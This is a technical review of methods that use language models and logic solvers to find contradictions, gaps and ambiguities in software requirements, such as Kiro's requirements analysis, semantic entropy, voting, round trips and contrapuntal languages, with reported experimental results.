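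Missing requirements are the hardest problem for any of these review arrangements to catch. Breaux and Singhal discuss tacit knowledge, which people don't express because they don't realise they have it or struggle to put it into words. Such knowledge rarely appears in models' training data, and models answer less accurately on subjects that the data covers thinly. A model may well flag that a payment system's specification lacks a rule for refunds, because thousands of documents describe one. But if the company stopped refunding gift cards after a dispute in 2019 and never wrote that down, neither that model nor a second one could detect the omission, even with a fresh context and a narrow question. A long-serving employee might notice it at once if asked to read the specification.

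## Translating plain-language requirements into logic to find contradictions and gaps

Some faults come from a combination of requirements that each look fine alone. A list of 40 requirements contains 780 pairs, and few reviewers will compare them all. A solver can, once someone translates the requirements into logic, which used to take an expert in formal methods. A language model can now draft the translation, but errors in the draft can make the solver's answers wrong.

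In May 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) added a check of this kind, called requirements analysis, to its coding tool Kiro. It is an optional step between writing the requirements and designing the software. A language model rewrites vague requirements and translates them into logic, and a solver then searches the logic for contradictions and situations the requirements don't cover. The developer sees only plain-language questions with suggested corrections, not the logic. According to Kiro's documentation page *Analyze Requirements*, the analysis takes minutes, and developers can skip it for small or well-understood specifications.

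### Rewriting vague requirements

A requirement such as "the system shall implement soft deletion" translates into a single true-or-false variable with no connection to anything else, so a solver has almost nothing to check. Kiro's makers noticed that most requirements drafted from a first conversation with the agent are too vague in this way, so the first stage rewrites them to name events, inputs, states and outputs.

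The rewritten requirements follow EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which is a small set of sentence patterns. "WHEN" introduces an event, "WHILE" introduces a state, and "IF ... THEN" introduces an error condition. Each sentence ends with what the system "SHALL" do, so it already has the condition and consequence that a logical rule needs.

The requirement in the first section for deleting a property had five acceptance criteria. The rewriting left two unchanged, amended three and added three more.

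| Criterion | Original | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Remove the record once the owner confirms | Mark the record as deleted and hide it from users |
| 4 | Implement soft deletion, keeping the record in the database for audits | Keep the marked record available to administrators and auditors only |
| 5 | Refuse to delete another owner's property (as a "WHEN" sentence) | The same rule as an "IF ... THEN" sentence |
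| 6 | None | Refuse if the property has active leases |
| 7 | None | Show an error if the property does not exist |
| 8 | None | Stop if the owner cancels at the confirmation prompt |

The model arrives at the added criteria by starting from a successful deletion and working backwards to what could prevent it.

SiliconANGLE's *AWS Kiro accelerates software development by proving code correctness* (2026), a report on the launch, credits the solver with finding conflicts between permanent and soft deletion. In Kiro's own account of this example, the language model finds the contradiction between criteria 2 and 4 while rewriting the requirements, before they are translated into logic, and resolves it by keeping the record. That is probably the right choice, since criterion 4 mentions audits. But Kiro questions the developer only in the two later stages, so a developer who had promised customers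 permanent erasure would have to notice the changed wording to catch this.

### From sentences to formulas

In the second stage, the model translates the criteria into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. The translation includes a list of variables with short descriptions, a rule for each criterion, and background facts left unstated in the requirements, such as the fact that a duration is never negative.

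If Kiro skipped the rewriting, a translation of the original criteria 2 and 4 could look like this:

```
(declare-const deletion_confirmed Bool)
(declare-const record_exists Bool)       ; after the deletion
(declare-const visible_to_users Bool)    ; after the deletion

(assert (=> deletion_confirmed (not record_exists)))       ; criterion 2
(assert (=> deletion_confirmed
            (and record_exists (not visible_to_users))))   ; criterion 4
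(assert deletion_confirmed)
(check-sat)
```

The symbol `=>` means "if ... then". The last assertion sets the case to check, in which the owner has confirmed. The solver returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, because the record would have to both exist and not exist.

The solver finds this contradiction only because both rules use the variable `record_exists`. If the model had written `record_removed` in one rule and `record_retained` in the other, the solver would return "sat" unless it also had a background fact stating that a record cannot be both removed and retained. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) test a similar system, VERIMED, on safety requirements for a dialysis machine. They reduce the risk of mismatched variable names by requiring every translation to use the same list of 85 variables.

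### Repeated translations and semantic entropy

The contradiction also depends on reading "remove" as "erase" rather than "hide". A language model that translates criterion 2 several times may produce "erase" in some translations and "hide" in others. Kiro uses this variation to detect ambiguity. It collects several translations of each criterion and has the solver group those that are logically equivalent, even if they are written differently.

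Hall and Eiers express the equivalence test as two queries. Let $\varphi$ and $\psi$ be two translations of a requirement, and let $C$ be the background facts. The translations are equivalent if the solver finds both of these formulas unsatisfiable:

$$C \wedge \varphi \wedge \neg\psi \qquad\qquad C \wedge \psi \wedge \neg\varphi$$

The left formula describes a situation that $\varphi$ allows and $\psi$ forbids, and the right formula describes the reverse. If either is satisfiable, the solver returns a case where the translations differ. For example, the dialysis requirements set one threshold for detecting air in the blood at flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another at "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations differed at exactly 200 mL/min, which is in both ranges.

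Semantic entropy measures how evenly the translations spread over the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect invented answers to questions. If $p_i$ is the share of translations in group $i$, and there are $k$ groups, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose that six of ten translations read "remove" as "erase" and four read it as "hide". Then

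$$H = -(0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.4 \log_2 0.4) \approx 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971$$

| Sizes of the groups among ten translations | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.47 |
| 6, 4 | 0.97 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.85 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 3.32 |

Kiro compares the entropy with two configurable thresholds. Below the lower one, it accepts a translation from the largest group. Above the higher one, the model can't translate the sentence reliably, so Kiro discards all the translations and somebody needs to reword the sentence. In between, Kiro works out where the two largest groups differ and turns the difference into a question. If the thresholds were 0.5 and 1.5 bits, for example, the 6–4 split would fall between them, and Kiro would ask whether the record should be gone or only hidden.

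Low entropy means that the model's interpretations are consistent, but they can still be wrong. If a model interprets "remove" as "erase" ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0 even if the author meant "hide". Farquhar and colleagues likewise present entropy as a way to catch arbitrary errors, not all errors. The score also doesn't measure how much a disagreement matters. A 6–4 split over whether a range includes exactly 200 gets the same score as a 6–4 split over whether to destroy a customer's data.

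Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, tested at AWS how often the largest group of equivalent translations is correct. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce several translations of each of 64 rules for configuring cloud services. For 44 rules, all the translations were equivalent. For the other 20, the team deployed configurations that followed or broke the rule, and an expert compared the results with the largest group's translation. That translation was right for eight rules, too strict for seven and too loose for five. The expert did not audit the 44 unanimous cases, so their accuracy is unknown.

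One of the 20 rules required logging for all methods (the operations that a web service offers) in part of a service. The ten translations fell into groups of four, three, two and one. The group of four accepted a configuration with no methods, because "every method has logging" is trivially true when there are none. The group of three correctly required at least one method. Kiro compares the two largest groups, so it would have produced the right question here, unless the entropy of 1.85 bits was above its upper threshold and it discarded all ten translations.

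Acar and Goldweber propose ordering the translations by strictness instead of counting them. They start with the strictest ones, which they assume are strict enough, and move to a looser one only if a language model judges that every situation it newly allows still satisfies the plain-language rule. For the 20 disputed rules, the result was right 18 times, too strict twice and never too loose. When the same model had to judge each translation as a whole, the result was too loose for five rules, and the model rejected every translation for another six. The model was evidently better at judging a small difference than a complete formula. In a further 152 cases, they confirmed that three choices were too loose, but they inspected by hand only the choices that a language model had flagged.

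### Queries for contradictions and gaps

In the third stage, the solver examines all the rules together. Kiro's makers illustrate this with five rules for an online shop.

| Rule | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A customer submits an order and the goods are in stock | Fulfil the order |
| R2 | A customer submits an order and the goods are not in stock | Place the order on backorder |
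| R3 | Always | Do not place any order on backorder |
| R4 | A customer cancels an order | Refund all payments |
| R5 | The order is already cancelled and refunded | Do not fulfil the order |

Let $p_i$ be the condition of rule $i$ and $q_i$ its consequence. Together with the background facts $C$, the rules form one large formula:

$$M = C \wedge (p_1 \Rightarrow q_1) \wedge \dots \wedge (p_n \Rightarrow q_n)$$

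$M$ is satisfiable if all the rules can hold at once. The shop's rules can, for example when nobody has submitted an order, because R1 and R2 then hold trivially. Checking that $M$ is satisfiable therefore doesn't reveal the contradictions, and the solver has to examine particular situations to find them. The following formulas correspond to the queries that Kiro's makers describe in words.

| Question | Formula | Sign of a fault |
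|---|---|---|
| Can all the rules hold at once? | $M$ | Unsatisfiable |
| Can all the rules hold in situation $s$? | $M \wedge s$ | Unsatisfiable, although $C \wedge s$ is satisfiable |
| Can two rules apply together but demand incompatible things? | $C \wedge p_i \wedge p_j \wedge q_i \wedge q_j$ | Unsatisfiable, although $C \wedge p_i \wedge p_j$ is satisfiable |
| Is there a situation that no rule covers? | $C \wedge \neg p_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg p_n$, leaving out rules that always apply | Satisfiable |

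For the situation "a customer orders goods that are not in stock", $M \wedge p_2$ is unsatisfiable. The solver also returns an unsat core, a small set of rules that cannot all hold. Here the core consists of R2 and R3, a conflict that a careful reader would probably spot too.

The conflict between R1 and R5 is less obvious. The formula $M \wedge p_1$ is satisfiable, because an ordinary new order for goods in stock breaks no rule. But if a customer resubmits an order that the shop has already cancelled and refunded, no program can follow all the rules. If the goods are in stock, R1 requires the shop to fulfil the order and R5 forbids it. If the goods are out of stock, R2 and R3 conflict as before.

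Some contradictions appear only when three or more rules are checked together. Suppose paid orders must go by courier or by post, batteries must not go by courier, and orders to islands must not go by post. Any two of these rules are compatible, but all three make it impossible to send a paid order for batteries to an island. The solver can find this contradiction by checking whether $M \wedge s$ is satisfiable, where $s$ describes that order, but it has to be given $s$ first.

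The query for gaps finds that none of R1, R2, R4 and R5 applies when nobody submits or cancels an order and the order is not already cancelled and refunded. (The query leaves out R3 because R3 always applies and would hide every gap.) Kiro's makers conclude that the specification needs another rule. The specification's author might reasonably answer that the system should do nothing in this case, and Kiro lets developers dismiss a question when the omission is intentional.

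The same query can miss a forgotten exception. In the original requirement for deleting a property, criterion 2 applies whenever the owner confirms, even if the property has active leases. The solver would count the case with active leases as covered, although the rule for it is wrong. The language model added the missing exception when it rewrote the requirement, a step that didn't involve a solver.

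Kiro also generates examples of behaviour that the rules allow or forbid. Since there can be too many to show, a language model picks those that seem surprising given the purpose of the feature. For instance, the rules may allow a system to use stored data when fresh data is available. The developer then confirms the behaviour or changes the rule. Unlike the queries for contradictions and gaps, these examples can expose a rule that is clear and consistent but wrong.

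### Older consistency checkers

Engineers checked requirements with logic long before language models could translate them. In NASA's FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), users write requirements in a restricted form of English with fixed places for the condition, component, timing and response. FRET translates these sentences into temporal logic by fixed rules, so the same sentence always produces the same formula and users don't need to compare repeated translations. But they do have to learn the notation and define their variables.

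FRET can also check whether it is possible to build a system that meets all the requirements no matter what inputs it receives over time. This is a stronger test than checking whether the requirements can all hold at one moment. VERIMED does not model time in this way, so Hall and Eiers have to approximate a requirement that a blood pump "stops and remains stopped" as a condition on the current state.

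Later tools were designed to accept ordinary sentences. *Working Document* (2025), a survey of the field, describes Req2Spec, which uses language processing to prepare requirements for Hanfor, a tool that checks them and generates tests. Req2Spec's developers tested it on 222 automotive requirements. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SAT-LLM, an early combination of a language model and a solver, found about four in five of the conflicts in its test, raised no false alarms, and did better than ChatGPT alone.

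### How good the translations are

Kiro's makers write that in their own evaluation, language models appeared quite good at translating individual criteria but weaker at supplying unstated domain knowledge. They give no figures for either. They also cite a 2024 study by MIT and Airbus researchers that found only weak evidence that language models could formalise requirements.

They also don't give a figure for how many requirements contain faults. The 60–90% range in their post comes from Larbi and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section. It is the share of valid code that gave wrong answers after the researchers deliberately damaged the task descriptions, not the share of real requirements that are ambiguous or contradictory.

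Hall and Eiers provide independent evidence on a similar task. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 64 published requirements for a dialysis machine into logic, and the solver accepted the first version of the complete translation. The solver found no contradictions and no rule whose condition could never be met given the background facts. When the model translated each requirement five times, the translations of 12 requirements (19%) differed in meaning.

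The model disagreed with itself a great deal on those 12. The average over all 64 requirements was 1.59 different translations, which works out at about four different ones among the five attempts for each flagged requirement. (Hall and Eiers also report that only 44% of all pairs of translations agreed. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since the 52 unanimous requirements alone should put the share above 80%.)

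VERIMED then gave the model the cases on which its translations disagreed and had it reword the requirements. Afterwards, all the translations of each requirement agreed, but the model had chosen which reading to keep. An author who intended a different reading would have to notice the change when reviewing the new wording. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the translations match what the requirements' authors intended.

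A model of a whole system is harder to write than a set of separate rules. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether 25 open-weight models could write 26 published TLA+ specifications. They tried four prompting methods, with 650 runs for each. The best method gave the model three examples, guided it through the parts of a specification and then supplied the plain-language comments from the original. Of its 650 runs, 162 produced specifications that the parser accepted, and 56 (8.6%) passed the TLC model checker.

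The other three methods scored 0%, but Bisharat and colleagues counted more than 97% of those failures as setup problems, such as missing modules, so the scores are weak evidence about the prompts. In a separate test of five commercial models using one of these three methods, the best model, GPT-5, passed TLC on 7 of the 26 specifications. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

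Many of the open-weight models' errors were obvious, such as semicolons from other programming languages or mathematical symbols that the parser does not accept. A tool can detect these and prompt another attempt. A specification that parses but describes the wrong system is more dangerous, and it can still pass TLC, which only checks it against the properties provided. A specification that leaves out half of the system's steps may still satisfy those properties.

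The results don't directly predict how well Kiro translates, because a single EARS sentence is much simpler than a protocol in TLA+. Contracts for small programs, such as those in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, are between the two in complexity.

### False alarms and missed faults

Even an accurate translation causes false alarms if the background facts are incomplete. Suppose the shop never reopens a cancelled order, so customers have to place a new one. The clash between R1 and R5 then cannot occur, but the solver will report it unless the background states that nobody resubmits a cancelled order. Kiro's makers call such unstated knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements and consider it the area with the most room for improvement. Kiro currently asks the model for background facts several times and keeps those that recur often enough. This probably works better for facts about shops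 in general than for the habits of one shop.

A wrong background fact can instead hide a real contradiction. If the shop does reopen cancelled orders but the model rules this out, the solver won't check the case where R1 and R5 clash.

A requirement can accidentally act as a background fact too. One dialysis requirement calls for an alarm if the pressure in a vein falls below a lower limit. Another states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the second statement is true, the alarm can never go off, so VERIMED flagged the alarm as redundant. Deleting it could be disastrous, because the alarm is needed when the second statement turns out to be false. The formula is the same whether that statement is a fact about the patient or a goal for the machine. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review the requirement, not as proof that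 it is unnecessary.

The translation can also invent or hide a contradiction. Miller (2026), in *How Neurosymbolic AI Keeps AI Coding Agents Honest*, writing from experience at AWS, gives the example of a system that must notify users of all account changes but lets them opt out of notifications. Translated literally, the rules conflict whenever an opted-out user's account changes. Most people would read the opt-out as an exception to the first rule. If the model builds that exception into its translation, the solver finds no conflict, and nobody asks whether users should be able to opt out of a warning that their password has changed. The overly literal translation is more useful here because it leads people to ask that question.

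A correct translation of consistent requirements can still describe the wrong behaviour. Hall and Eiers altered each of the 64 dialysis requirements in turn, for example by changing a threshold or requiring the wrong action. One original requires a disconnection and an alarm if the dialysis fluid is colder than 33 °C, and the altered version requires the opposite. All 64 altered sets of requirements were still consistent, so the consistency query detected none of the faults. VERIMED detected 63 of them, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the correct original, which doesn't exist when an author makes the same mistake in a first draft.

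## Comparing independent readings of the same intent

An author with a first draft of a specification has no correct version to check it against, but can get a second reading of the same request. If two people, or two runs of a model, separately translate the request into logic and arrive at the same meaning, that is some evidence that both are right. The previous section treated disagreement between translations as a sign of ambiguity. The methods in this section also treat agreement as a reason to accept a specification without asking its author.

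The value of agreement depends on how often mistakes coincide. Suppose that a model translates a request correctly with probability $p$, that separate translations succeed or fail independently, and that two wrong translations have the same meaning with probability $c$. Two right translations always agree, so the probability that two agreeing translations are right is

$$P = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2\,c}$$

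If the model is right 90% of the time, two translations that agree are correct with probability 99.7%, even with $c = 0.25$. If it is right only a third of the time, the same $c$ gives 50%. Agreement is therefore the weakest evidence on hard tasks, where it would be most useful. The true probability is likely to be lower, because a hard passage tends to cause errors in both translations at once.

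| Method | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Many translations of the same text | A misreading that is more common than the right reading |
| Round trip | A formula with a second formula, written from a description of the first | A condition that the first formula left out |
| Blind back-translation | A description of the formula with the original requirement | A difference that the description blurs or the comparison overlooks |
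| Independent implementations | The behaviour of programs written from the same text | A mistake that the programs share |
| Contrapuntal languages | Formulas written in two differently structured languages | A mistake that recurs in both languages |

### Voting among translations

In a vote, the largest group of logically equivalent translations wins. This works as long as the right reading is the most common one.

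Dai and colleagues show how comparing independent readings fails on HumanEval/135, a small programming task. The program must return the largest position at which a number in a list is smaller than the number before it, or -1 if there is none. Positions start at 0, so the answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is 1. Qwen3.6-Flash, a fast model, translated the task 30 times. Eight of the translations made the same mistake, and only five were right.

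Write $\text{drop}(r)$ for "the number at position $r$ is smaller than the one before it", and $\text{last}(r)$ for "there is no drop after position $r$". The most common translation was

$$r = -1 \;\lor\; (\text{drop}(r) \land \text{last}(r))$$

This formula accepts the right answer for every list, but it also accepts -1 for every list, so it is too loose. Moving a bracket is enough to correct it:

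$$(r = -1 \;\lor\; \text{drop}(r)) \;\land\; \text{last}(r)$$

Now -1 also has to satisfy $\text{last}$, which means that the list contains no drop. A program that searches backwards but stops just before reaching position 1 returns -1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3]. When the specification is used to check this program, the corrected formula rejects that answer, which the winning formula accepts.

Taking more samples would make the result worse. If the model's true rates are 5 in 30 for the right reading and 8 in 30 for the wrong one, the right reading gets more votes than the wrong one about one time in six with 30 samples, and less than one time in 100 with 300 samples. Voting removes random mistakes, but it reinforces a mistake that the model makes more often than it gives the right answer. The largest group was also wrong for most of Acar and Goldweber's disputed cloud rules.

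A vote among different models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on multiple-choice questions about law. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

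Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and looked at the questions both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
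| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this pattern, because two models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly are counted as sharing a mistake. Still, models shared mistakes far more often than they would by chance, which gives little reason to expect that better models will make voting safer.

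Multiple-choice questions offer only a few ways to be wrong, so these percentages probably overstate how often two wrong formulas would coincide. Forecasts don't have this limitation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. (A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which would account for some of this.)

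### Round trips between logic and plain language

A round trip tests a formula by describing it in plain language and translating the description back into logic. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A model carries out three steps, each without any memory of the others:

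1. It translates the rule into a formula.
2. It describes the formula in plain language.
3. It translates that description into a second formula.

A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. In the first pass, they were equivalent for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of law. When they differed, the model decided which step had gone wrong and repaired it, up to three times. This raised the share to between 78% and 86%.

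The diagnosis was the weak point. GPT-5.2 identified the first step as the failure 83% of the time for the traffic rules and 97% of the time for the wildlife rules, using a prompt that told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first failure. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction, those shares fell to 9% and 16%. Using Claude Opus 4.6 for the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 for everything else raised the share of equivalent formulas to 91% and 95%.

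These percentages measure consistency, and a consistent pair of formulas can still be wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues also had a small language model compare each original rule with the description from step 2. It classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that had passed the solver's check and 28% of those that had failed. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the formulas are correct. The small model also makes mistakes, so neither percentage is exact.

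This weakness arises because step 3 works only from the description and never uses the original rule. If the model accurately describes the wrong formula for HumanEval/135 as allowing -1 for any list, an exact translation of that description produces the same wrong formula, and the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission in step 1 can go unnoticed in this way. If steps 2 and 3 worked perfectly, every formula would pass, including the wrong ones. The check detects mistakes in step 1 only indirectly, because a rule that confuses the model once is likely to confuse it again. A model that describes formulas more accurately could therefore make the round trip less useful.

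### Blind back-translation

The obvious remedy is to compare the description with the original text. Claimcheck, an open tool that Midspiral announced in February 2026, does this for code that comes with lemmas, which are statements proved in Dafny. fernanda explains in *New open tool* that a model first translates each lemma into English without seeing the requirement the lemma is supposed to express. The tool then compares this translation with the requirement and flags any discrepancy.

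The model doing the first step must not see the requirement, because it may otherwise read the requirement into the lemma. For example, the sorting specification only requires the output to be in order. A model that has just read "sort the list" could easily describe this as "the output is the sorted list". A model that hasn't is more likely to write that no element is larger than the next one. Comparing that description with the requirement can then reveal that the specification doesn't connect the output to the input.

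Instructions in a software package listed on Socket sort the disputes into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Example for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | The lemma is always true | The output equals itself |
| Weakened postcondition | The lemma promises less than the requirement | The output is in order |
| Narrowed scope | The lemma covers fewer cases | The result is right for lists without repeated elements |
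| Wrong property | The lemma is about something else | The output has the same length as the input |

(The examples are illustrations, not cases from the tool.) For each dispute, the coding agent suggests correcting either the Dafny code or the text of the requirement, and it makes the change only if the user agrees.

Unlike a round trip, this check can detect a condition that the formula leaves out. But it replaces the solver's exact comparison with a language model's judgement of two English texts. The one-way arrow in the common-elements specification, which human reviewers overlooked, would be hard to detect this way. False alarms are likely too. In Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment, the descriptions were wordier than the laws, and the small model often judged the descriptions stricter even when the formula was faithful.

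The design of claimcheck is sensible, but the announcement gives no test results from which to judge its accuracy, such as the share of faulty lemmas it detects or the share of correct ones it wrongly flags.

### Independent implementations

Independent readings of a plain-language specification can be compared without formal logic. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two language models and comparing the visible behaviour of the programs they write. If the programs behave differently, the specification is probably ambiguous at that point. Monperrus offers this as a rule of thumb and does not measure how well it works.

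The idea comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. Its promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

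Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 127 tests, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

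The specification apparently did not cause the shared faults. Other researchers had used an earlier version, and Knight and Leveson had removed the ambiguities found in it. They attribute the shared faults they describe to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical computing. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

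*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of those 48 failed on the same test in 429 of the million further tests, compared with an expected 115.

Most of the shared failures had a single cause. Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit in a circle with a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages.

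The abstract attributes many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but the analysis finds an ambiguity in only two conditions. Both require the program to compare angles, and the specification doesn't settle which of two mathematically equivalent angles to use. Because the program compares numbers with limited precision, the choice changes the result in borderline cases. Monperrus's comparison is meant to expose gaps like this, but someone would have to separate them from the much more common programming mistakes.

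Comparing only two programs could also miss many failures. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these 21 programs (58%), both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. They would probably also give the same wrong answers, since a true-or-false condition can be wrong in only one way.

Voting still improved reliability. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. One bad program inflated this difference by accounting for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

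These experiments measure whether programs follow a specification, not whether the specification describes what its author wants. If a specification clearly requires the wrong sorting order, good programmers will all follow it, and comparing their programs will not reveal the error. The Shape of Code notes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing shared mistakes, but its author knows of no published study that has tested this.

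### Contrapuntal languages

Dai and colleagues try to reduce shared mistakes by having the model write the specification in two formal languages. They call the languages contrapuntal if both can express the task but their formulas have different structures. The model has to work out how to express the same idea in each language, which they hope will make it less likely to make the same mistake both times.

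The languages are made separately for each task:

1. The model translates the task into ordinary logic until it has ten well-formed translations, called seeds.
2. An algorithm cuts every seed into fragments in two different ways, and the fragments become the building blocks of the two languages. The solver Z3 chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every seed, but never with the same structure.
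3. The model translates the original task ten times in each language.
4. Z3 compares the results across the languages. The method accepts a specification if it is equivalent to at least one written in the other language.

The wrong formula for HumanEval/135 shows what a difference in structure means. Here are two ways of cutting it, where an underscore marks a place to fill in:

| Building blocks | The formula written with them |
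|---|---|
| `minus1_or(_)`, `drop_and(_)`, `last` | `minus1_or(drop_and(last))` |
| `minus1_or(_)`, `and(_, _)`, `drop`, `last` | `minus1_or(and(drop, last))` |

Both lines mean the same thing, but the first is a chain of three blocks and the second has four blocks and a branch, so renaming the blocks can't turn one into the other. If the languages differed only in vocabulary, the model could write the same formula twice in different words, and the comparison would be no better than a vote.

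Seeds can help even when they are wrong. In the HumanEval/135 example, the wrong translations contained the main parts of the right one, so the model could reassemble them. Translations in both languages contained blocks that prevent a formula from accepting -1 unconditionally, and the formulas that matched across the languages were right.

### How often the accepted specifications are right

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 161 tasks from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and on 175 harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They used GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, and ran Qwen3.6-Flash both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. They compared contrapuntal languages with a vote, a round trip and direct generation, which keeps every well-formed translation. Each method had 30 model responses per task.

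A specification counted as correct if it accepted every correct output in the tests and caught every buggy program. There were 779 buggy programs for HumanEval+ and 2,587 for LiveCodeBench, 1,618 of which were real wrong submissions. The table gives the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct, averaged over the tasks where the method accepted at least one.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct generation | Round trip | Vote | Contrapuntal languages |
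|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | HumanEval+ | 16.7 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | HumanEval+ | 22.7 | 39.6 | 35.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | HumanEval+ | 30.9 | 54.1 | 42.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | LiveCodeBench | 7.0 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | LiveCodeBench | 8.6 | 18.0 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | LiveCodeBench | 12.5 | 28.6 | 29.2 | 58.9 |

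Contrapuntal languages did best in every row. Averaged over the rows, 49% of their accepted specifications were correct, compared with 28% for the round trip and 27% for the vote. The margin is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 36 percentage points over the round trip and 7 to 37 over the vote.

The improvements of 12.0% and 42.9% over the strongest alternative given in the abstract are relative gains, equal to about 5 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 14 on LiveCodeBench. They are calculated by pooling all the accepted specifications instead of averaging over tasks. In the pooled figures, the round trip was slightly ahead in one of the six settings.

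About half of the specifications the best method accepted still failed the correctness test, but mostly in less dangerous ways. With Qwen3.6-Flash on LiveCodeBench, every accepted specification that passed the tests with correct outputs also caught all the buggy programs. The others either rejected a correct output or took the solver too long to check. A specification that is too strict is less dangerous because it usually makes a later proof fail, so somebody will notice it.

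The main drawback of contrapuntal languages is low coverage. They accepted a specification for only 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for the vote and 64.6% and 52.0% for the round trip. Multiplying coverage by average correctness gives a rough idea of what a developer would get from 100 tasks.

| Method | HumanEval+, correct | HumanEval+, not correct | LiveCodeBench, correct | LiveCodeBench, not correct |
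|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 24 | 49 | 10 | 39 |
| Round trip | 24 | 40 | 10 | 42 |
| Contrapuntal languages | 15 | 15 | 4 | 5 |

Contrapuntal languages deliver fewer correct specifications than the simpler methods but far fewer faulty ones. For the remaining tasks, the developer knows that the method found no answer. Much of the low coverage is due to the models' limited ability. The ten seeds included a correct specification for only 39.2% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, so a method that accepts a specification for half of the LiveCodeBench tasks must often be wrong.

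A vote can also be stricter, for instance by accepting the largest group only if it contains most of the translations. Dai and colleagues did not include such a vote in the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from using two languages and how much from accepting a translation less often.

The method used 1.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the vote and 2.5 times as many as the round trip. It used 50,000 to 66,000 tokens per task on HumanEval+ and 83,000 to 99,000 on LiveCodeBench. That is reasonable for an important specification, but a lot for a routine one when the most likely result is no answer.

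### How much the second language reduces shared mistakes

Dai and colleagues also measured $c$, the probability that two wrong specifications have the same meaning. When both specifications were written in ordinary logic, $c$ was 25.2% on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. With one specification from each contrapuntal language, it was 21.9% and 5.7%.

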